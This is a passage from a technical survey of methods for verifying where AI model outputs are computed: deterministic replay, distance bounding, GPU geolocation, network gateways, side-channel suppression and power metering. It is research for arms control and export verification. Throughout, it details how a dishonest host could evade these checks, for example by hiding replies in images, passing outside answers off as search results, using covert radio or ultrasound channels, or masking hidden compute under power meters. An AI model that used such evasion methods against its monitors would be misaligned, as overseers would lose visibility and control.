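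Recording the batch size lets a verifier check an output, but it doesn't rule out outside influence. Other customers' requests come from outside the boundary, and their number affects the rounding. An outsider with a copy of the model could work out which batch size would change the chosen token when two are nearly tied, then send the right number of requests at the right moment. The host would record the batch size truthfully, and the verifier's replay would match exactly. With 64 possible batch sizes, this could let in up to 6 bits per token, although at most positions every batch size would give the same token. CoRun's fixed batches or batch-invariant kernels would prevent this.

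An inspector looking for hidden work might prefer ordinary kernels to batch-invariant ones. Cankaya points out that batch-invariant kernels stop outputs from revealing the batch size, so a host could more easily add unreported requests to a batch.

### Untested on production systems

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang, another popular serving system. It compared the full list of next-token scores and required every bit to match. vLLM's mode passed every test with Llama 3.1 8B, but both systems failed in every category with Gemma 3 4B. In one vLLM configuration, changing the batch left only 193 of 296 results identical.

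Qin and colleagues also used the same vLLM configuration to compare generating a reply token by token with processing the finished text in a single pass, as a verifier would. Only 5 of 384 results matched. A difference in the last bits seldom changes the chosen token, but the verifier again has to allow for cases where the top tokens have nearly equal scores.

Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also used a computer-checked proof to show that batching and memory management can't change its results, provided that the compiler and a few other components work correctly. Vosti generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but is slower than either system's ordinary mode.

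Commercial services probably leave more room for outside influence than a laboratory set-up. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and arranged the replies as a tree that branches wherever two replies diverge. About 5% of the points in the tree had more than one continuation. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B on their own equipment, the figure was 0.2%.

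Many services also use speculative decoding, which neither Karvonen and colleagues nor Rinberg and colleagues have tested. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which would leave more room for outside influence unless the verifier could also check the drafts.

The published figures for slack come from ordinary models and prompts. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find prompts that produce many more near-ties. A dishonest host could also train a model to produce near-ties, then commit to its weights like any other host.

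A verifier could guard against both by adding up $\log_2 |A_t|$ over each reply and rejecting any reply whose total exceeds $m$ bits. At most $2^m$ texts could then pass. If a text were written by choosing uniformly at random among the acceptable tokens at each position, every text within the limit would have a probability of at least $2^{-m}$, and the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. But a strict limit would also reject many honest replies. At 0.08 bits per token, a limit of 20 bits would allow only about 250 tokens.

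## Can timing or cryptography show that one machine worked alone?

Rerunning a model can't show where the work happened, so an inspector needs evidence tied to a place. Researchers have tried to get it from timing limits set by the speed of light and from calculations that are hard to share between machines.

### Measuring distance with a clock

Stefan Brands and David Chaum introduced *distance bounding* in 1993. If a reply arrives a time $t$ after the question and $c$ is the speed of light, the responder can be no farther away than

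$$d = \frac{ct}{2}.$$

One millisecond therefore means at most 150 kilometres, and one microsecond at most 150 metres.

In their protocol, the device first commits to a list of random bits $m_1, \dots, m_k$. In each of $k$ rounds, the verifier sends a random bit $a_i$ and times the device's reply. The device immediately returns $a_i \oplus m_i$, which is $m_i$ flipped if $a_i$ is 1. Finally, the device opens its commitment and signs all the bits. To seem close, a distant device has to reply before $a_i$ reaches it, so it must guess $a_i$ in each round. Over 30 rounds, its chance of guessing every bit correctly is $2^{-30}$, about one in a billion.

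The device does almost no work while it is being timed, because a signal can travel during any time allowed for work. In *So Near and Yet So Far*, Clulow, Hancke and colleagues (2006) broke several wireless versions of this timing test with a device that sent some of its guesses early. They also found that ordinary communication channels, which are not designed for minimal delay, weaken the bound.

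### Accomplices around the claimed position

Timing a reply measures the distance to whatever sent it. If a distant host gives its key and random bits to an accomplice next to the verifier, the accomplice can answer every question on time.

Using several verifiers doesn't solve this. Suppose verifiers A and B are 600 kilometres apart and a machine is supposed to be halfway between them. Each verifier sends half of a challenge, timed so that both halves reach the midpoint together, and the machine must combine them and reply at once. Two accomplices can imitate the machine from 60 kilometres to either side, with nothing at the midpoint.

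| Milliseconds | Honest machine at the midpoint | Accomplice on A's side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | | Receives A's half and sends a copy to the other accomplice |
| 1.0 | Receives both halves and replies | |
| 1.2 | | Receives B's half from the other accomplice and replies to A |
| 2.0 | The reply reaches A | The reply reaches A |

*Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) proved that no protocol can securely verify a position in the standard model, where colluding attackers can copy and forward messages freely. Assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard doesn't help, according to *Beating Classical Impossibility of Position Verification* (2021).

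Chandran and colleagues did find protocols that are secure if attackers can retrieve only a limited part of a very large message. Other researchers have tried quantum signals, which in general can't be copied. But attackers who share enough entangled particles in advance can defeat any such protocol, as *Breaking the Bounded Entanglement Barrier for Quantum Position Verification* (2026) explains. The signals also have to cross open air, where many are lost.

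These results show that a verifier can't identify one particular spot from outside, but timing can still limit how far away a helper could be. A helper has to receive the question and return something useful before the deadline, and no signal can travel faster than light, however many helpers there are. If the verifier's clock is beside the machine and the answer is ready within a microsecond, everything that used the question to shape the answer was within 150 metres. The verifier can't tell how many machines within that distance took part.

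### Locating AI chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, so its officials want to know where the chips end up. In a delay-based check, a trusted server at a known place, called a *landmark*, sends a nonce to the chip. The chip signs the nonce with its own key, and the landmark times the reply. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists this among the methods that could be in use within about a year and rates its effectiveness as high, although it provides little information about chips still in transit or in a warehouse.

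One proposal is to use delay checks all the time and send inspectors when something looks wrong. Inspectors can be deceived too. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme involved showing inspectors non-working copies of the servers with serial-number stickers on them. A copy with no working chip could not have answered a landmark's delay check.

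Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried to locate rented GPUs without using a manufacturer's key. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of $c$, so a round trip of $\rho$ puts the machine within

$$r = \frac{1}{2}\rho \cdot \frac{2}{3}c.$$

They used 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices, to locate an NVIDIA B200. The nearest probe measured 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the machine within 79 kilometres of that probe. They discarded one probe whose result was physically impossible for its registered position. The others placed the machine within 44 kilometres of the data centre where it was supposed to be, and ruled out 11 decoy sites.

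Accuracy depends on having a landmark nearby. An older V100 GPU could be located only to within 270 kilometres. In another measurement with 30 landmarks, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres, and the delays alone could not distinguish the claimed site in Sofia from Reykjavik. The formula also assumes that the host uses fibre. Radio signals travel through air at nearly the full speed of light, so if the host has its own radio link, the 79 kilometres should be about 118.

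A slow reply is not evidence that a chip is far away, because congestion, indirect routes or deliberate delay by the host can also slow it. Petrie and colleagues point out that deliberate delay can protect privacy, since a chip could delay its replies until they only just show that it is in the permitted country.

A relay like the one in the cuckoo attack is a more serious problem, because a proxy in a permitted country could answer on time for a chip in a forbidden one. Alpay and Alpay propose detecting such a relay by fingerprinting the chip. Each of a GPU's processing units takes a slightly different time to read from memory, and Alpay and Alpay argue that a proxy could not reproduce the registered chip's pattern. In their tests, one chip's pattern hardly changed during six hours of heavy use and perfectly distinguished it from a chip of a different model.

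This may not be enough against a dishonest host. The RIPE Atlas probes timed a connection to an open network port, so another computer at the declared site could answer them while the GPU was elsewhere. The fingerprint is also a set of measurements rather than a secret key, so a host that controls the machine could perhaps record it and replay it later.

Signed replies depend on the chip's private key staying secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies this key as the main security issue, because anyone who extracts it can make the chip appear to be elsewhere.

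Knowing which country a chip is in may be enough for export control, but even its exact location doesn't establish locality, because a chip in the right place can still forward its prompts to another machine.

### A checksum with no time to spare

*Software-based attestation* uses a clock to check what a machine is running, without a key in the hardware. The best-known system is *Pioneer*, which Seshadri, Luk and colleagues published in 2005. The verifier sends a nonce, and the machine calculates a checksum over the program it is supposed to be running, including the checksum code. The nonce changes the calculation each time, so the host can't compute the checksum in advance.

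A host that has altered the program could keep a clean copy elsewhere in memory and calculate the checksum from that. To prevent this, the checksum code has to run as fast as the processor allows, so that redirecting each read to the clean copy takes extra time. If each pass through the loop normally takes 20 processor cycles and the redirection adds one, a checksum that should take one second will finish 50 milliseconds late.

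The verifier has to know exactly which processor is doing the work. If the host can send the nonce to a machine twice as fast, that machine finishes in 500 milliseconds. Even with another 100 milliseconds of network delay, the reply arrives well before the deadline. Pioneer assumes that the machine under test gets no such help, so it assumes the isolation that a proof of locality is supposed to establish.

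In *SAGE* (2023), Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues applied software-based attestation to GPUs. An ordinary processor would struggle to stand in for a GPU because GPUs are so fast, but a newer GPU might be able to.

### Testing GPUs by speed and memory

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) asked what an inspector could learn about a GPU if neither the GPU nor its host computer could be trusted. They built four tests that each load a different part of the chip.

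| Test | What the GPU has to do | What the researchers observed |
|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Try inputs until a hash falls below a target | Solving times vary widely, and a language model on the same chip makes them longer |
| Delay function | Square large numbers repeatedly, with each step needing the one before | Times vary much less, and grow steadily with the number of steps |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply matrices with 32,768 rows and columns on the circuits that AI models use most | Larger models running alongside cause longer delays |
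| Memory test | Hash random parts of a large block of data held in the GPU's own memory | The reply is much slower if the data is elsewhere |

The hash puzzle and the delay function ran on an NVIDIA T4, and the other two tests ran on an H100. The memory test needs only an occasional challenge, but the other three use a lot of power because the GPU has to work on them continuously.

For that test, the inspector fills 60 GB of the H100's memory with random data that can't be compressed. At an unpredictable moment within each two-minute period, the inspector sends nonces, and the GPU must hash them together with parts of the stored data. If the host has moved the data to the computer's main memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. In 550 trials, this added more than 350 milliseconds. A model with 72 billion weights took up so much memory that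 some of the test data no longer fit, which the inspector could detect from the delay.

Monfared and colleagues describe their results as indications of how a GPU is being used, not as proofs. They set no formal passing threshold and did not measure how often the tests would flag an honest host or miss a dishonest one. To detect outsourcing, they suggest a fingerprint based on how each type of GPU rounds numbers. This identifies the GPU model but not the individual chip, so they acknowledge that a host could pass the work undetected to another GPU of the same model.

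That exception is critical for locality because a second H100 holding the same 60 GB could answer from 3,000 kilometres away. The round trip by cable would take about 30 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the time gap between a pass and a failure.

The tests might still help an inspector catch careless forwarding. If a data centre sends its customers' prompts elsewhere, its own GPUs will be mostly idle and will solve the puzzles faster than busy GPUs would. But the host could hide this by running pointless work on them.

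### Proving that someone knows the whole secret

Cryptographers have studied the related problem of showing that a secret exists in full in one place. In a *proof of knowledge*, someone convinces a verifier that they know a secret, such as a private key, usually without revealing it. *Complete Knowledge*, by Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, points out that such a proof can succeed even if nobody knows the secret.

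The paper's main example is vote selling. Alice creates her voting key inside a TEE that will use it only to sign ballots for Bob. She can then sell a guarantee that she won't vote for anyone else. If the election authority asks her to prove that she knows the key, the TEE produces a valid proof, although Alice has never seen the key and can't use it freely. Several machines can do the same with *multiparty computation*, in which each holds a piece of the key and they calculate the proof together, but none learns the whole key.

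A *proof of complete knowledge* is meant to rule this out by forcing the secret to appear, unencrypted, somewhere a person can read it. One version uses a second TEE that only receives the key, shows it to Alice on request, and signs a statement that it has done so. This works only if the TEE is secure and nobody can run one TEE inside another.

The other version relies on an ordinary proof of knowledge by Claus Schnorr. Alice's secret is a number $w$, and her public key is $g^w$. She picks a random number $k$ and sends $g^k$. The verifier replies with a challenge $c$, and she answers with

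$$s = k + cw.$$

The verifier can check $s$ against the public values. One answer reveals nothing about $w$ because $k$ hides it, but two answers with the same $k$ give it away:

$$w = \frac{s - s'}{c - c'}.$$

If $k$ is 5 and $w$ is 7, for example, the challenges 2 and 3 produce the answers 19 and 26, whose difference is 7. Real systems do the same arithmetic modulo a large prime.

Kelkar and colleagues combine this with a hash puzzle of the kind used to mine Bitcoin. Alice has to find an input whose hash is below a target, and each input must contain a valid pair of $c$ and $s$. The rules limit the number of attempts per pair, so she will almost certainly need to try many pairs. She sends only the winning pair to the verifier, who learns nothing about $w$. But her hashing hardware has received many pairs with the same $k$, and anyone who reads its input can calculate $w$ from two of them.

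The time limit is so short that only a special mining chip can meet it, and these chips accept only unencrypted input. Kelkar and colleagues compare a chip that computes 154 trillion hashes per second with 10,000 processors that each compute 72 million. In a five-second round where one hash in $10^{14}$ succeeds, the mining chip finds 7.7 solutions on average and almost always finds at least one. The 10,000 processors together find 0.036 on average. They have about a 3.5% chance of winning a round and about a three-in-a-million chance of winning more than half of eight rounds.

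An attacker with enough processors could still win, because hash puzzles are easy to divide among machines. The mining chip is about 214 times as fast as the 10,000 processors combined, so matching it would take roughly two million processors.

*On the Pitfalls of Modeling Individual Knowledge* (Ciszewski, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs fewer resources. The security argument treats each hash as a single step that needs the whole input. Real hash functions process a long input in pieces, so a machine can hash the first part and pass on only the intermediate result. A TEE could therefore process the part that contains the secret-bearing pair and leave the remaining attempts to a fast machine that never receives that pair. The paper demonstrates practical attacks of this type and proposes modified schemes that avoid the problem.

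Even a sound proof shows only that *some* party could have read the secret. If Alice rents a mining chip from a stranger, the stranger may learn her key while she does not. Kelkar and colleagues consider this guarantee sufficient to deter vote selling, because few people would accept a bribe if it meant exposing a key that also controls their money.

### Putting the hashes in sequence

*SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) removes the need for mining chips by making the prover calculate the hashes one after another. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra machines can't speed up the chain by dividing it.

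Machines that are trying to keep the secret in pieces are at a large disadvantage here. They have to exchange messages at least once to calculate each hash, and they can't start the next hash until they finish. Suppose an ordinary processor can calculate five million hashes per second in sequence. Two machines with a round-trip delay of one millisecond can calculate at most 1,000 per second. A multiparty calculation may need many more exchanges per hash, which would make the gap larger.

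The machines could calculate a few of the hashes together and the rest normally, but the proof is designed so that those other hashes contain enough information to recover the secret. Because network delay now slows the cheaters so much, the honest prover needs far fewer hashes and could use standard hardware.

The verifier doesn't have to repeat the whole chain. SPoCK builds on a *proof of sequential work*, which lets someone show that they carried out a long series of steps in order. It uses the version from *Simple proofs of sequential work* (Cohen and Pietrzak, 2018), and the memory this version needs can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of steps.

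Network delay doesn't affect a TEE, because the whole secret is inside one chip. D'Antona and colleagues therefore propose a second version that needs a lot of memory throughout. This memory requirement may be less of an obstacle to a TEE now that Intel has expanded the protected memory in its server processors.

### From a secret to a model's answer

A proof of complete knowledge doesn't show that a text was computed locally. If a host sends a prompt abroad and downloads the reply, the host's machine then has the entire reply in readable form and would pass any test of whether it has the text. The proof also doesn't show that *only* one machine has the secret, so the host could prove that it knows a prompt and then send a copy to someone else.

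SPoCK slows down machines that have to hide a secret from each other, because they must communicate at every step. A version in which the sequential work was the model's own calculation would be useful, but a dishonest host and its outside helper would avoid this slowdown because they don't need to hide anything from each other. The host can send the whole prompt in readable form, let the helper do all the work, and receive the answer in a single round trip.

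That leaves the clock, and language models are slow by its standards. The ordinary server in the CoRun test needed almost 20 milliseconds for each step. If a verifier allows 20 milliseconds per token, a signal at the speed of light can travel to a machine

$$\frac{300 \text{ km/ms} \times 20 \text{ ms}}{2} = 3{,}000 \text{ km}$$

away and return. By cable, the limit is about 2,000 kilometres. The remote machine also needs time to calculate, so if it takes 10 milliseconds per token, it has to be within 1,500 kilometres, or 1,000 by cable.

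Even these limits apply only if the helper has to wait for a new question at every token, which it normally doesn't. Once it has the prompt, it can generate the whole reply and send the tokens in a continuous stream. Distance then delays only the start of the reply, where users already expect a pause while the model processes the prompt.

A verifier could try to make the helper wait by releasing the random number for each token only after receiving the previous token. The helper would then not know in advance which token the sampling rule would select. But most tokens are easy to predict, as Karvonen and colleagues showed with their wrong-seed test, so the helper could usually guess correctly and keep working. Where two tokens were both likely, it could prepare a continuation for each and let the host's machine use the one that the random number selected.

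To exclude every machine more than 150 metres away by timing alone, the verifier would have to receive each token within a microsecond of releasing its random number. A server that takes 20 milliseconds per token is 20,000 times too slow.

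## How can a whole data centre be made the boundary?

A host can leave a busy data centre's cables connected and let a verifier record everything that passes through them. An auditor later picks some of the replies and checks that the recorded inputs account for them. This avoids disconnecting thousands of other customers each time one customer wants a certificate.

Outside signals still reach the machines, but if rerunning the declared program with only the committed weights, the prompt and the agreed random seed produces the same reply, those signals did not change the text.

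The recording device is a *network tap*, which copies the traffic on a cable. Stock exchanges already use taps to timestamp trades. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports that two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, have built prototypes for checking AI workloads.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a simpler measure that limits how much data servers may exchange but ignores the content. Training a model across two servers used about 1 gigabyte per second, while answering prompts used about 10 kilobytes per second. A limit of 1 megabyte per second would block ordinary training. But at two bytes per token, it would still let in 500,000 tokens from outside every second, so proving that no outside computation influenced the output requires a record of the content.

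### One packet through the gateway

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes such a recorder, designed for two governments that have agreed to limit AI but don't trust each other. Their *Secure Gateway Device* sits between a data centre's AI machines and the outside world. The verifier receives only hashes of the traffic, and the host keeps the traffic itself in case an auditor asks for it.

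A packet that carries part of a prompt goes through these steps:

1. The host's front-end server decrypts it.
2. The gateway overwrites every header field that the sender could have chosen freely.
3. The gateway holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule.
4. A processor hashes the contents of a group of packets and sends the hash to the verifier along a separate optical fibre.
5. A splitter on that fibre gives the host a copy of everything the verifier receives.

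The reply takes the same route in reverse. If the machines inside also encrypt their own traffic, the gateway hashes the encrypted version, and the host stores the keys so that an auditor can decrypt it later.

**Rewriting the headers.** A packet's header contains delivery information, such as a port number, that the sender can partly choose. A program can send one bit with each connection by choosing between port 5000 and port 5001. At 1,000 connections per second, that adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway replaces the port with a random one and keeps a table of the replacements so that replies still reach the right program. It also fills any padding with zeros.

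**Re-timing.** A sender can also signal by varying the gaps between packets. In a 10-millisecond window, a 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry about 625,000 small packets, so the number sent could encode about 19 bits. The order of the packets could encode far more, because the host controls all the outgoing connections and can interleave them as it likes. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose that the gateway send a fixed number of packets per connection in each window, in an order the gateway assigns. The host could then signal only by opening and closing connections, which is much slower.

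The simplest optical splitter is two glass fibres fused together, so that some of the light in one passes into the other. It contains no electronics. The host hashes its own copy of the traffic and checks that the verifier received those hashes and nothing else.

The verifier's processor could still leak the host's secrets through the timing or exact colour of its light pulses. The host prevents this by receiving the hashes on its own equipment and sending them out again as fresh pulses. Another splitter lets the verifier's processor confirm that the host has not altered the hashes.

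### Random numbers that neither side can choose

The gateway can't fill the header fields by a fixed rule, because an attacker who can predict them may be able to take over a connection. The values have to be random, but if the host picked them, it could use them to send messages, and if the verifier picked them, it could use them to leak the host's secrets.

The two sides therefore generate the numbers together. The host's device picks a random string $a$, and the verifier's device picks $b$. Each publishes a commitment to its string, and only then do both reveal them. The gateway uses

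$$a \oplus b.$$

For example, if $a$ is 0110 and $b$ is 1011, the result is 1101. Neither side can adjust its string after seeing the other's, so the result is random if at least one of them chose at random. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk and use them strictly in order, which avoids delaying the traffic. Both sides watch the outgoing packets through splitters and check that every field has the right value.

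With this arrangement, the two governments do not have to agree on a chip. Each side needs to trust only its own processors, because it can check what the other side's processors send. The parts that both sides must trust are simple optical components, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

A trusted shared chip would be much harder to build. Researchers have created malicious circuits by changing only the trace chemicals in the silicon (Cankaya, 2026, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*). The layout stays the same, so even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal the change. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that two nuclear powers could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

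Nobody has yet built the complete gateway. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, but other researchers have built header-rewriting devices that keep up with links of 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### What each side has to store

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a data centre with 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second. They assume that every token travels in its own 200-byte message, which is wasteful but common in chatbots. The host would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. With one hash per token, the verifier would store another 200 petabytes. Compression and larger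 messages could reduce both storage figures by several orders of magnitude.

Hashing each token separately would also expose the text, because the verifier would have only about 200,000 tokens to try. A chip like those used to mine Bitcoin could try about $5 \times 10^{20}$ combinations in a month, enough to recover almost seven tokens of plausible text. Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending at least ten tokens per message, or computing each hash over about 100 packets.

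Larger groups make it harder to match the hashes to individual replies. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token in each, and the data centre sends a reply of 120 tokens followed by one of 70. The first hash covers all of the first reply and 30 tokens of the second, and the remaining 40 fall under the next hash, together with someone else's text. A customer therefore can't check a reply against the hashes directly. The host has to keep a list, called a manifest, of which replies belong to which hashes, and an auditor has to check that list against the traffic.

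### Measuring what the inputs don't explain

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal for a 2026 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, starts from a similar recorder, called an *interlock*. All traffic to and from the host's machines passes through the interlock, which records commitments to the encrypted data. The verifier periodically selects an output at random. The host must then show that a permitted computation, run on the recorded inputs, predicts that output well.

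Information theory offers a natural way to measure how well. If the computation gives the actual token a probability $p$, the unexplained information is

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p} \text{ bits}.$$

A token predicted with 99% probability leaves about 0.014 bits unexplained, and one predicted with a probability of 1 in 8 leaves 3 bits. Better predictions therefore leave the host less room to send out the results of undeclared work.

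Even a small remainder per token adds up across a data centre. Cankaya and colleagues assume 0.1 bits per token, based on the slack Rinberg and colleagues measured. With 200,000 GPUs at full output, this comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The exact replays they demonstrated would remove most of this capacity, provided the host records details such as the batch size.

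Faked failures would leave a smaller gap. If a reply can be up to 8,000 tokens long, the point at which a "hardware fault" interrupts it can carry about 13 bits. At the normal failure rate for 200,000 GPUs, about 96 failures a day, this adds up to only about a kilobit a day. But 13 bits of influence over a single reply could still matter for locality.

### Repeating the work without revealing it

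The auditor has to repeat computations that involve the host's weights and its customers' prompts. The workshop proposal describes three ways to do this confidentially.

| Method | Main benefit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The host's computers repeat the work in an enclosure that the verifier controls | The verifier can keep outside help away from the computers | The host's secrets are in a room that the other side controls |
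| The verifier's computers repeat the work in an enclosure that the host controls | The verifier can rely on its own computers | Those computers handle the host's secrets, so the host has to block every way out |
| The host supplies a zero-knowledge proof | The verifier's machines never handle the secrets | Proofs still take far more computing than the original work |

Cankaya's working paper recommends an isolated room inside the host's data centre, so that confidential data never leaves the building. The room contains at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They should use different hardware and software, so that one flaw can't compromise all of them.

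The verifier uses a one-way link to send the hashes it wants to check into the room, and the host supplies the matching data. Each cluster confirms that the data match the hashes, repeats the computation and compares the result with the recorded reply. Nothing leaves the room unless all the clusters agree, and by default they release only the hashes they checked and whether there was a problem.

Fast AI chips are too complex for either side to trust fully, so each cluster also contains a much simpler controller. The controller gives the AI chip the inputs but not the reply that the host recorded, so a compromised chip can't just copy that reply.

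The room needs stricter protection than the rest of the data centre. The verifier's computers inside it are programmable and have access to model weights, so Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. A computer could also be programmed to leak one bit at a time by disagreeing with the others, so the two sides have to agree on how many faults they will tolerate.

The verifier and the host also need a procedure for handling a failed check. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory and cause a mismatch that looks the same as one caused by cheating. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but the checks won't deter cheating if the host can dismiss every mismatch as a fault.

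### Outside help can arrive as a prompt

Cankaya and colleagues want to stop the results of hidden work from leaving a data centre. A proof of locality has to deal with information entering the data centre. This is harder to check because an auditor can predict a reply from the prompt but can't predict what a customer will type. Cankaya and colleagues accept this and place no limit on hidden messages in prompts.

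Suppose a verifier sends a difficult mathematics problem to test a model. The host's front-end server decrypts the problem before it reaches the gateway, so the host can pass it to a larger model elsewhere. The host then adds the larger model's solution to the prompt, disguised as a web page found by its search tool. The declared model copies the solution into its reply. All the hashes are correct and the replay matches, because the solution was among the recorded inputs.

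An auditor who opens the record would see the solution there, so the gateway makes this kind of help visible but doesn't prevent it. To exclude it, the verifier has to require the host to reproduce the reply from only the original prompt and instructions it committed to beforehand, as with a proof of correct computation. Help hidden elsewhere in the traffic could then influence the reply only within the slack.

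Like any replay, this doesn't show where the computation happened. The host could run the declared model in another building and hide the replies in a photograph attached to another request. A program in the monitored data centre would extract the replies and send them out at the right time. The replies would pass the replay, and the monitored GPUs would be free for other work.

The photograph wouldn't have to be large. At 16 bits per token, a 300-token reply takes up 600 bytes, so a one-megabyte photograph could hide more than 160 replies in a tenth of its data. The auditor would have the photograph on record but might see nothing unusual about it.

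However, the host would have to hide its messages from future detection methods as well as current ones because, as Cankaya points out, auditors can re-examine old records with better software.

The gateway could also disrupt hidden messages by rewriting the inputs without changing their meaning, for example by recompressing each photograph. Cankaya and colleagues leave this to future research because it could make the service worse. Rewording a prompt would be a particular problem if the verifier wants to know how the model answers that exact prompt. Limiting the amount of incoming data might work for a text service, but a service that analyses video has to accept a lot of data.

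A smaller boundary would at least reduce the number of machines that could have helped. Cankaya suggests that the boundary could enclose as few as several hundred chips when the workload is answering prompts. Another 2026 workshop paper, *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, argues that answering prompts naturally divides into separate compartments but training a leading model does not. The paper proposes protocols for checking that a data centre's workloads stay separate.

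### Who guards the building?

A gateway is useless if the host can run another cable out of the building. All of these designs therefore depend on physical security, but they differ in how much of it they specify.

| Design | What it assumes or requires |
|---|---|
| Secure Gateway Device | Someone monitors the building so that all traffic has to pass through the gateway. The design does not cover how. |
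| Interlock | The host's machines are isolated except for their link through the interlock. Two of the three recomputation methods also need a secure enclosure. |
| Cankaya's working paper | Continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the people who enter, the taps' cables, and any radio or sound from the servers. Inspectors also check random samples of the equipment. |

Cankaya expects guarding to remain necessary for the foreseeable future, because no seal or camera is reliable on its own against a capable state. This makes the method more intrusive than a cryptographic proof, since the host has to let a rival's inspectors into the building, even though they never see its data.

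A host could also design a new building for the purpose. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities with strict internal partitions and *data diodes*, links that carry data in only one direction. RAND aims to protect models from foreign governments, rather than to convince a foreign government that the owner isn't cheating. Cankaya prefers equipment that a host can add to existing data centres, because an agreement might have to take effect within weeks or months.

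### Signals that avoid the cables

Computers also give off radio waves, sound and heat, and a host could use any of these to get information past the gateway. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists the data transmission speeds that researchers have achieved with such methods.

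| Route | Speed in an experiment |
|---|---|
| Radio waves from ordinary memory chips | 100,000 bits per second through 15 cm of concrete |
| Ultrasound through air, with special equipment | 180,000 bits per second over 6 metres |
| Vibration through steel, with special equipment | 17 million bits per second through 6 cm |
| Power cable, using software alone | 1,000 bits per second |
| Magnetic field through a metal cage | 40 bits per second over 1.5 metres |

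Heat changes too slowly to carry much information, so MIRI doesn't propose defences against it. For the other routes, the defender has to make the signal weaker or the background noise stronger. The maximum speed of any such channel is

$$C = B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right),$$

where $B$ is the range of frequencies available, $S$ is the power of the signal and $N$ is the power of the noise. To limit a radio channel with a range of one gigahertz to 1,000 bits per second, the noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal.

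MIRI thinks a combination of cheap measures could make a whole data centre the boundary. A sheet-metal enclosure would surround each group of eight server racks, and a jammer inside would drown out any signal. A sensor could still detect a hidden transmitter, either by measuring during brief pauses in the jamming or by subtracting the noise, which the verifier generates and therefore knows. Filters would block signals on the power cables, and the cooling water would fall through air at one point so that sound couldn't travel along it.

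The parts for eight racks would cost between $35,000 and $150,000, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price. This doesn't include the guards and inspectors. Taking ten racks apart to look for hidden devices could destroy equipment worth tens of millions of dollars. The estimates come from three weeks of research, and nobody has tested the whole arrangement. MIRI is least certain about the price of the power filters, which manufacturers now build mostly by hand.

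The target is to limit unapproved traffic across the boundary to a few kilobits per second, since blocking all of it would be far more expensive. At 5 kilobits per second, copying a model with 70 billion weights would take more than three years. But a 300-token reply contains only about 4,800 bits and would get through in one second.

At 16 bits per token, a leak of 5 kilobits per second brings in about 310 tokens per second, less than a sixth of what Cankaya and colleagues estimate one GPU produces. That is too little to replace the work of a whole data centre, but easily enough for a host to bring in one important answer. The verifier would still need to replay that answer to rule out a change in its content.

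### What a power meter can rule out

A host might hide finished replies in its incoming traffic, so an inspector would like independent evidence of how much work the monitored machines did. A meter on the power cable can provide some, because every calculation uses electricity and the meter doesn't rely on the host's chips or software. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work such a meter could miss.

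The same operation can use different amounts of energy. On an NVIDIA A100, one operation on 16-bit numbers took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly depending on which numbers the chip was multiplying. The inspector has to allow for the higher figure, so a host that arranges its declared work to need only the lower one can use the remaining energy for undeclared work.

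Suppose the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. The host saves up to 1.09 picojoules on each declared operation, and a hidden operation on 8-bit numbers can use as little as 0.51. That saves enough energy for about two hidden operations per declared one, or 90% of the chip's declared capacity. The inspector also can't be sure how much power the chip uses when idle, which leaves room for another 26%. In total, the host could hide 1.16 times as much work as the chip could do in the whole period at its declared setting. This can exceed one because the chip processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

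This is a worst case, and it counts hidden operations that achieve nothing because they only multiply zeros. Kimpson and colleagues also tried an actual disguise. They matched the energy use of an honest run while doing extra 8-bit work, and hid 41% of a chip's capacity. An inspector with only a meter could therefore miss a large amount of computing.

The limit falls if the inspector knows more, as the next table shows. Each row adds a condition to those above it.

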